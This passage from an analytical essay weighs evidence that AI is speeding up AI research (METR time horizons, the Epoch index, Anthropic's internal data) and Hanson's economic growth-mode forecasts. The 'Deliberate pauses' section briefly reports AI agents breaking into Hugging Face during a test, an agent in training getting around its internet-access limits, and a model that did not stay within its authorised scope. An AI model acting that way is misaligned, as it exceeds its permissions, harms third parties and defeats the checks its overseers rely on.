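Crossing the threshold also doesn't mean that the acceleration will last. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the loop with a fixed number of chips and assumes that software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient before reaching its limits. Some parts of the software have much less room to improve. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Parts that AI can't improve also limit the gains from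 improving the rest, which is known as Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that progress is likely to come in spurts, accelerating for a while and then stalling until AI can improve the part that is holding it back.

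## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The feedback argument predicts that AI's own work will make AI progress faster and faster. Fast progress alone is not a sign of this feedback, because AI companies multiply their spending every year, and that would bring fast progress even if people did all the research.

Hyperbolic growth also has a recognisable pattern. In the equation given earlier, the growth rate at any moment is

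1/(B·w)

where B is the same constant as before and w is the time left until the growing quantity becomes infinite. So the growth rate doubles each time half of the remaining time has passed. If it takes two years to double once, it doubles again within one year and then within six months, whatever the value of B. A better training method could also double the growth rate, but the rate would then stay at its new level until somebody found another improvement.

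### METR's time horizon

As described earlier, METR measures progress by the length, in human time, of the tasks that a system completes half the time. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon. METR times experts on each task, lets the system attempt all of them, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this as a logistic curve, which can be written as

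P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, because P is 50% when t = h. If h is four hours and k is 1, the system completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The system itself may work much faster or slower than that, since only the human time counts.

In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon's doubling time with a larger set of tasks:

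| Start of the period | Doubling time up to January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days |
| 2023 | 131 days |
| 2024 | 89 days |

Feedback could explain the shrinking doubling times, but so could a single change in 2024, from one doubling every seven months to one every three. Because the periods overlap, that change would produce a similar table. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's older tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

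METR's tasks have become too easy to show whether the doubling time is still shrinking. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or longer. When a system completes most of those, METR has few failures from which to estimate the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, so it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. According to the educational organisation Globaia, the best system had reached about 17 hours by April 2026.

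METR is also unsure how long people need for the tasks. METR (2026) estimated that correcting these times might cut the leading systems' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut. A 30% cut is half a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the recent pace, so it would change the trend very little.

A more serious problem is that the horizon depends on the kind of task. METR (2026) notes that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. METR's tasks are also "cleaner" than most paid work, and METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks.

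Ramez Naam thinks this makes the trend a misleading guide to research. His November 2026 post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds much shorter horizons in real work than on METR's tasks. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have if it had followed METR's trend.

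If that is right, AI is speeding up AI research less than the test results suggest. But staff probably give better systems messier jobs, which would hold the success rate down even as the systems improved. Naam's evidence also includes little or nothing from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable data.

### One bend in the line

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures the ability of AI systems using more than fifty tests, so it can still rank new systems when the older tests have become too easy for them. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI calculates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. A later Epoch AI analysis found a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, the figure mentioned earlier.

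Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to this index, so a straight line would correspond to exponential growth in efficiency. A strengthening feedback loop would make the line curve upwards. If growth were hyperbolic and the pace rose from 15 to 30 points a year over one year, it would reach 60 six months later and 120 three months after that, and the score would become infinite by the end of the second year. If the slope had instead changed only once, the pace would stay at 30.

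Epoch AI tested for this in April 2026 by fitting several curves, one of them hyperbolic, to four measures of AI ability and comparing how well each curve predicted held-out results. Two straight lines with one break between them predicted best for three of the measures, including the index and METR's horizon.

The timing of the break suggests a cause other than feedback. Epoch AI notes that the break roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Matheus Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argued that it came at least 18 months before AI coding tools really helped researchers. He doubts that the tools helped much before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex came out in September 2025. If he is right, AI's own work can't explain the acceleration of 2024.

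Popst also suspects that the faster pace is temporary, because companies have been scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, similarly forecasts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the rest.

Epoch AI's test can't settle whether progress has since begun to curve upwards, because looking for a single break may miss a more gradual acceleration, as Epoch acknowledges. The size of a point on the index also depends on modelling assumptions, as *General capability* argues by comparing the index to IQ. As with chess ratings, a different scale could turn the straight line into a curve. So a bend in the index is better evidence of feedback if other data show AI doing more of the research at the same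 time.

### How much of the research does AI do?

Most figures on this come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024.

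Researchers also choose questions, design experiments and interpret results, so eight times as much code may not produce eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models of how coding contributes to research, and found in every one that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output (Kwa, 2026). He had to assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

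Doubling a researcher's output doesn't double the pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from early 2026, estimated that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

Anthropic published a more detailed measure in September 2026. As Globaia describes it, the company divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated Claude's part in each on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). Claude "leads" a task if it takes a high-level request and does most of the work, and a person then approves the result. The share of work that Claude led rose quickly over six months:

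| Month of 2026 | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work led by Claude | 1% | 3% | 12% | 14% | 22% | 26% |

No task reached level 5. Claude rated the tasks, which is an obvious weakness, but its ratings exactly matched those of staff 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. This suggests that Claude's ratings are about as good as anyone's, but also that the levels are hard to tell apart.

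OpenAI made a comparable claim on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026). It said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set its priorities. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

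Google's leaders have described the same process without publishing measurements of it. The blog post *2027* quotes co-founder Sergey Brin saying in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor.

An independent test from July 2026 had a less impressive result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

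Two projects are too few to establish a success rate, and the companies have since built better models. Still, the failures are consistent with Anthropic's own report that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse than they are at judging which goals to pursue. Similarly, in a list of 62 research tasks, Epoch AI rates AI as already leading in writing code and launching training runs, but as only an aid to thought when people decide what to work on or how to divide computing power.

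### METR's investigation of Anthropic

None of these figures measures whether AI is improving faster as a result. Anthropic has set a threshold for when AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached this point.

An earlier Anthropic report on the same subject, from February, relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

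This time Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR's findings, published on 5 November, are less reassuring than Anthropic's August report. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

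The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Globaia gives the slopes as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 since. The estimate depends on which models METR includes:

| Basis of the estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7× |
| METR, Anthropic's models including newer unreleased ones | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
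| METR, other companies' models added | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2× (possibly 1.3–3×) |

The 1.4 figure could be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and spent part of the following year catching up. But it could be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these tests.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but can't explain why it lasted. METR attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain.

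One big step during this period, Claude Mythos Preview, seems to have had causes other than help from AI. The model was far ahead of its predecessors in the spring of 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, quotes Anthropic as saying that the people involved confirmed they had made the advances behind it without much help from AI. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% applies to October 2026 and not to the whole year.

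Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything from the published report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to verify, but argues that the details would help other developers go faster. He also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promises a report with Anthropic's analysis.

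Staff opinion is much less reliable evidence. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate of a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

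METR acknowledges that its estimate could be too high or too low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. But the estimate could be too low for future progress if AI takes over more kinds of research and speeds progress up further.

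The finding of a twofold pace doesn't quite contradict Anthropic's statement in August. If AI accounts for 80% of a twofold speedup, then AI alone makes progress about 2^0.8, or 1.7, times as fast. The AI Futures Project forecasters, who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, also use 1.7. Whether Anthropic has reached its threshold therefore depends on whether the threshold includes every cause of the acceleration or only AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was not describing her own study, thought Anthropic had probably crossed it.

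### A single jump or a loop?

The pace of progress has roughly doubled twice, from 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024 and from 15 to 29 in October 2025. If both doublings lay on one hyperbolic curve, the next would have taken nine months, half the 18 months between the first two. The pace would have reached 58 points a year in July 2026 and would become infinite in April 2027.

METR fits a single slope to its figures, which run to October 2026. This is only weak evidence against this particular curve, because the two changes come from different versions of the index and each slope is an average over many months. The better reason to reject the curve is that AI can't have caused the first change. A feedback loop could have started only with the second, which did come just after the coding models that Popst singled out.

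A real loop could also double the pace without leading to an explosion. At the strength that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, which is below the threshold, progress would settle at about 2.4 times the pace that people and computing power would produce on their own. We would expect to see a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone on the way there. METR's result is therefore compatible with a loop below the threshold, and showing that the loop had crossed it would require a further rise in the pace.

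Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, which is consistent with the rise in the share of work that Claude leads, from 1% in March to 26% in August. But the index apparently didn't bend a second time during those months. Perhaps the tasks Claude took over weren't the ones holding up progress. Or the effect may not have had time to appear, since a new method improves the index only after someone has trained a model with it.

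The loop may also be stronger in some kinds of research than in others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham, 2026) compares finding improvements to picking apples, some of which are harder to reach. AI agents should do well at finding better prompts and better software for running a model, because they can test many ideas with little compute. They should do worse at the first and largest stage of training, where testing whether a change works at full scale takes a lot of compute. Cunningham describes research by AI agents as self-sustaining if each generation, without human help, improves the next by more than the previous generation improved it. A loop could meet this condition for a while by collecting the easy improvements, and then stall.

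METR found no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or ideas would stop progress within the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the published version.

Forecasts for 2027 differ mainly in whether they treat the speedup as a single jump or expect it to feed on itself. If the pace stays at its present level, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate, according to Globaia. If the speedup feeds on itself, the AI Futures Project's model predicts four to five. The project's six authors all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. As recently as August, even the most bullish of them gave less than a 4% chance to a pace as fast as the one METR found.

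Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman reply in *Scheme* that a single jump fits the data equally well. If the jump came from one larger training run, and the real speedup is a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, they would expect superintelligence around 2030. In a September paper, more than 20 researchers noted that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating research projects of several months by mid-2028, according to the magazine *Exame*.

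Recent scores on the public Epoch index may be a sign of further acceleration. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174, from the 167 that GPT-6 Astra scored in September. At the usual rate, a gain of that size would take half a year, but this one took about two months. However, records arrive in jumps even when the trend is steady, and scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds new models. Several more records at the same pace would be much stronger evidence.

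### Deliberate pauses

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people would choose not to have one. In 2026, some companies did briefly pause some of their training. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

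OpenAI went further after 20 September, when an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tools. A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

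These pauses responded to particular failures, and their direct effect on progress was probably small. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point on the Epoch index. A longer pause could matter much more if there is a strong feedback loop, since it would also delay the work of every later generation.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that doesn't depend on a failure. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. METR was working inside Anthropic when the essay appeared, and found that the company's pace was still about double its old level in October.

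METR's findings led to stronger demands. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano called for a pause until researchers are much better at securing AI systems and making them do what people intend. Writers at the AI Futures Project want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher and build its own within a few months, which is a version of Vinge's old objection to a ban.

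## Does economic history point to another jump in growth?

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, bases another argument for very fast growth on economic history rather than computers. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides the history of the world economy into a few long periods called growth modes, each with a steady growth rate. Each new mode was over a hundred times faster than the one before, so if another one follows and resembles the earlier ones, the economy will double in weeks.

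### Two million years in 54 points

Hanson needed figures for gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, for dates long before anyone kept accounts. The economic historian Brad De Long had just constructed such a series. Until recently most people lived close to subsistence, so the economy grew roughly in proportion to population. De Long took other people's population estimates and estimated the small differences in output per person from the rate of population growth. Roodman notes that Hanson was the first to study output instead of population over such a long span.

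De Long's figures for dates before 10,000 BC relied on 40-year-old speculations by one author. Hanson replaced them with two newer population estimates, about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BC. He dated the second estimate to 750,000 BC. The resulting series had 54 data points.

Hanson added an earlier growth mode for comparison. Since animals became common about 550 million years ago, the largest animal brain has doubled in size roughly every 34 million years. Brain size isn't economic output, but he thought it was the growth that mattered before any creature could have an economy.

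### Two ways to fit the curve

Hanson's first model adds up four exponentials. Each represents a kind of activity growing at its own rate, so a fast-growing one can start out too small to notice and eventually outgrow the rest. The best fit had doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. By his measure, its average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which went to infinity in 2004. But the 58-year exponential doesn't match any obvious period of history. It seems to be there only because a sum of the other three would make the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

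His second model therefore has three modes and lets each transition be sharp or gradual. If x is the old mode's contribution and y the new one's, world product is

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, combination. With a = 1 it is a plain sum. For any a above zero, the economy's growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, in which the new mode has a weight of

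yᵃ / (xᵃ + yᵃ).

The weight is one half when x and y are equal. If a is large, the weight rises quickly as y overtakes x, and if a is close to zero, it rises slowly over many doublings. Hanson takes a value of a above 1 as a sign that the new mode replaced the old one, and a value below 1 as a sign that each helped the other. This fits what we know about the two transitions, since farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry gave farmers better tools.

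| Mode | Doubling time | Starts to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150× | unknown |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250× | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140× | 0.094 |

The two values of *a* describe very different transitions. For farming's weight to rise from 10% to 90%, farming had to gain on hunting by a factor of about six, or 2.6 doublings. For the same rise, industry has to gain on farming by about 67 doublings, which takes some 430 years, from the early 1800s to the 2230s. According to this fit, the world is only halfway through the Industrial Revolution, which is why the economy has not yet doubled in 6.3 years. The average error is 1.7%, hardly better than the first model's, but Hanson preferred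 the second model because all its modes have a natural interpretation.

### A doubling every two weeks

Hanson uses each past speed-up as a sample of what the next one might be. If the next speed-up is as large as the one from hunting to farming, the economy's doubling time will fall by a factor of 246, from 6.3 years to 1.3 weeks. A speed-up as large as the one from brain growth to hunting gives 2.1 weeks, and one as large as that from farming to industry gives 2.3 weeks.

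To estimate the date, he assumes that the industrial mode will last for as many doublings as an earlier mode did. The answer depends on whether he counts all the growth in world product that the mode caused, including growth before it became dominant, or only the mode's own doublings after that point.

| Industry lasts as long as | Next jump, counting growth in world product | Next jump, counting the mode's own doublings |
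|---|---|---|
| Farming | 1976 | 2067 |
| Hunting | 1996 | 2075 |
| Brain growth | 2072 | 2120 |

Suppose the jump is as gradual as the Industrial Revolution and becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

One could apply the same reasoning to later jumps. If every mode lasted nine doublings and was 150 times faster than the last, the two-week mode would be over in four and a half months. The next would double every two and a half hours and last a day, and the one after that would double every minute. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that such a cascade ends in a singularity, even though each step is ordinary exponential growth. Hanson expects the economy to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next jump, so he doesn't predict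 an endless series. Even a mode that doubled only every two years would multiply the economy by a million in 40 years.

Hanson gave several caveats. The economy might already be near its limits, which would rule out a faster mode. He considered his dates less reliable than his growth rates, and he called the results "fantastic", but added that a correct forecast of farming or industry would have seemed equally fantastic beforehand. His wording also became more cautious. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. A later version, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, has "could see", and in the abstract of the December version, Hanson (2000), he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode.

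### The 2008 version

Hanson presented the argument to a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. By his estimates, the hunting economy doubled every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 and the industrial economy every 15. Each new era grew 60 to 250 times as fast as the one before, so he argued that the next economy should double in "a week to a month".

The first two doubling times are the earlier ones, rounded. The third differs because Hanson now used the growth that economists had measured instead of the mode with a 6.3-year doubling time that, in his second fit, would take over later. This cut industry's speed-up over farming from a factor of about 140 to about 60.

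The forecast doesn't quite follow from these numbers. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. Dividing 6.3 years instead gives nine days to five weeks, close to what he wrote, so he may have combined the new speed-ups with the old doubling time. Three weeks to three months would still be astonishing, but the difference shows how much the forecast depends on a growth rate that only one of his models contains.

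### How much can two transitions tell us?

Hanson wrote that the three answers of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks suggest a "remarkably precise estimate", but only two of them come from changes in an economy. The third compares an economy with the size of brains.

If speed-ups vary randomly around a typical value, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the three past speed-ups give a standard 90% range of about five days to five weeks for the next doubling time. Without brain growth, the range becomes 16 hours to seven months. The central estimate barely changes, but the range widens because the two remaining speed-ups are too few to show how much speed-ups vary. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the past doubling times as exact.

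Dropping brain growth has a larger effect on the date. If we count growth in world product, only the comparison with brains puts the next jump in the future. The other two comparisons put it in 1976 and 1996, so either the jump is overdue or the modes don't last for similar numbers of doublings.

Adding an earlier transition also changes the forecast. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson suggests that before brains began to grow, genomes doubled in size about every half billion years. Brains doubled every 30 million years, which is only about 17 times faster. If the next speed-up were also 17-fold, the new economy would double every four months to a year.

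The choice of model matters even more. Under the sum of four exponentials, which fits the data almost as well, the next doubling time could be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. A few countries have come close to a 4-year doubling time in their best years, and most people would not call growth at that rate a singularity.

Hanson's other forecasts also varied a lot. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message to a mailing list that June, he gave a doubling time of one month to four years and expected the change within about 50 years. The same month, he wrote in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) that growth trends pointed to a transition in about a century and a half. A later version of his main paper, quoted in Econlib's *Nonlinear Think* (2004), predicts a doubling time of seven to sixteen days within about 70 years. This variation makes any single number hard to take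 seriously, though it isn't a fault, since he was exploring different models.

A good theory of why modes change could make up for the lack of examples. Hanson suggests that a faster mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, or that a larger economy might have more chances to stumble on one. Neither idea explains why the speed-up should be about a hundredfold. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a 2020 forum post, Roodman writes that he has seen no simple theory that produces growth in episodes. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky likewise finds no strong reason why modes should follow a pattern, but considers Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess. That seems fair if the guess is that growth will become much faster, perhaps this century, rather than that the economy will double every two weeks.

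### Guesses about the distant past

The population figures behind De Long's series are doubtful. Many of those from 10,000 BC onwards come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes the atlas's method as "educated guess-work". Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traced one widely used set of estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph. He concluded that we know very little about how fast economies grew before modern times.

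Such errors have a limited effect on Hanson's doubling times. He assumes the population rose from 10,000 to about 4 million over two million years, which is 8.6 doublings. If it started at 100,000, there were 5.3 doublings, and the number of hunters doubled about every 375,000 years. A tenfold error in the starting population therefore changes the doubling time by a factor of only 1.6.

The guesses are a bigger problem for the claim that growth was steady within each mode. Hanson has just two estimates for almost the whole hunting era, and he had to choose the date of one of them. They lie close to a single exponential, but so few points can't rule out long periods of stagnation, or collapses followed by recoveries. Garfinkel suspects that growth before farming was especially irregular, because changes in climate and human biology probably affected the population more than economic growth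 did.

The small average error is also less impressive than it sounds. A historian who fills gaps with a smooth curve produces data that smooth curves fit well. Each of Hanson's models has eight adjustable numbers, whereas a hyperbola has two or three, so we would expect his models to fit better even if they were wrong. Paul Christiano made this objection in reply to Garfinkel, and added that three exponentials fit the data since 1500, the best we have, very badly. (He thinks a single smooth but noisy curve is more plausible.)

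Roodman objects that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in this field, never systematically tests how well his curves fit the data. A proper test requires specifying how the errors should behave if the model is right, and usually they should be independent. Hanson's errors aren't independent, because he found that world product drifted above and below his curves for 500 to 1,500 years at a time. Even so, Roodman is open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes. When he fitted his own smooth model to data up to 1700, the size of the economy in 1820 was somewhat unexpected under that model.

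### Has the 6.3-year mode arrived?

One part of the second fit is now easy to check. If industry became the larger part of the economy in 2020, the growth rate that year should have been halfway between the farming and industrial rates. It would have been 5.7% a year, which doubles the economy every 12.5 years, and rising toward about 12%. Between 2000 and 2019 the economy should have grown about 2.7-fold.

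According to Roodman, it doubled in that time, which is 3.7% a year. Growth has stayed well below 5.7% since then, apart from the rebound from the pandemic in 2021. It has also slowed over the longer run. A comment quoted in *Hyperbolic growth* puts world growth at about 6% a year in 1965 and about 3.5% three doublings later. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report from the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, finds that growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. It attributes this to families having fewer children as they got richer, so that more output no longer led to more people and more ideas.

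Hanson had some warning of this. When he refitted his models using only data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials predicted that the economy would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model predicted only 22-fold growth, because it had industry becoming dominant in 2060. Adding data from the twentieth century, with its fast growth after the Second World War, made that date 40 years earlier. Slower growth since then would presumably make it later again or lower the estimated growth rate of the industrial mode.

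The forecast of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks starts from the 6.3-year doubling time, so doubts about that figure apply to the forecast too. If the economy instead doubles every 19 years in the industrial mode, as it did from 2000 to 2019, then industry grew only 48 times faster than farming, and the same three past speed-ups give a next doubling time of between four weeks and five months. The idea of growth modes could still be right after this correction, but the forecast is much less precise than its original range suggests.

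### What would set off the next jump?

The historical pattern does not identify what would cause the next jump. Hanson settled on machine labour by ruling out other candidates. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy, transport and construction are each a small part of the economy, so improving any one of them would soon bring diminishing returns. Even radical nanotechnology, he argued in 2008, would mainly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of American output. Wages, by contrast, made up about two thirds of income.

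He thought that the first human-level machines would probably be simulated brains. The first might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost perhaps thousands. He gave three reasons why this would speed up growth. Making a worker would take much less time than raising and educating a person, which alone could double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing. And in a faster-growing economy, people would buy and study more computers, so computers would improve faster still. His argument doesn't require machines to be smarter than people or to redesign themselves.

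Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put numbers on the idea. In his simplest model, labour, computers and all other capital contribute to output with weights α, γ and β. General technology improves at rate g, the human population grows at rate n, and computer prices fall at rate p. While people do the work, steady growth in output is

(g + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ).

Once machines can do any job and are cheap enough to employ, it becomes

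(g + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ).

Hanson chose α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, g = 1% and n = 1.5%, with computer prices halving every two years, which makes p about 35%. The first formula gives growth of 4.3% a year, and the second gives 45%, or a doubling every 18 months. In the second formula, falling computer prices have a weight of 0.27, up from 0.02, and slow human population growth no longer matters. The denominator is also smaller because the economy can make its own workers, so each round of investment adds more to the next.

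If computing per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI currently estimates, the model gives 16 months. If people keep a few jobs that only they can do, and the model gives those jobs a weight of 0.05, Hanson's estimate rises from 18 months to 27.

Hanson called these assumptions conservative because technology in the model improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does. When he let technology improve with experience, lowering labour's weight from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth accelerated continually instead of settling at a steady rate. Because the results are so sensitive to small changes, the model shows that explosive growth is possible in theory but can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

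So the mechanism and the historical pattern support each other less than they might seem to. The conservative model predicts a doubling time about 40 times longer than two weeks. The same paper mentions that one of Hanson's extrapolations from history gave a median forecast of a one- to two-year doubling time by around 2025. That would have matched the model well, but growth hasn't reached that rate. The missed forecast doesn't test the mechanism, because in the model computers hardly affect growth until they do most jobs.

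The machines would have to do physical jobs as well as office work. The economist Arnold Kling, writing in Econlib (2008), doubted that a simulated brain could direct a body to catch a baseball, since it would never have learned to do so in that body. A reader replied that a robot at the University of Tokyo could already catch a ball travelling at 300 kilometres an hour. Kling's objection applies at most to simulated brains, because a machine that learned the job in its own body would do just as well. But the economy needs machines that can do thousands of physical jobs cheaply, not just catch balls.

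In his post on factories, Hanson explains how growth could be faster than in his conservative model. Factories can produce equipment worth as much as themselves within weeks or months, but more equipment is of little use without more workers. If factories could make the workers too, output would be proportional to capital, and capital could double every month or so. That assumes machine workers could build chip factories, mines and power stations in weeks instead of years. He thinks factory-made workers would come before any intelligence explosion, which he regards as only one of thousands of imaginable feedback loops. Since history contains perhaps five great jumps, he argues, nearly all such loops must be too weak to cause one. This is a good reason not to infer an intelligence explosion from the historical pattern, but the same reasoning applies to factories that make workers.

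## Is growth a single curve that runs to infinity?

Hanson divided history into separate periods of steady growth. Other researchers have fitted a single smooth curve to much the same data, in which growth keeps accelerating and becomes infinite on a calculable date. If they are right, the steady growth of the past century is an exception to the normal pattern of acceleration.

### The population curve

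The best-known example is the population curve mentioned at the start, which the physicist Heinz von Foerster published in the journal *Science* in 1960 with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Their 24 estimates went back to the time of Christ, and the formula they fitted was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / w^0.99

where N is the number of people and w is the number of years left until 13 November 2026. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%. It gives 179 billion people a year before the date, some 60 trillion the day before, and infinitely many on the day itself.

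Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so each extra fly makes life harder for the others and the population levels off. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people, by contrast, can communicate, so a larger population cooperates better against nature and grows faster. They gave their date a margin of error of five and a half years. According to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025), the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

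The table compares the formula with later estimates of the population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
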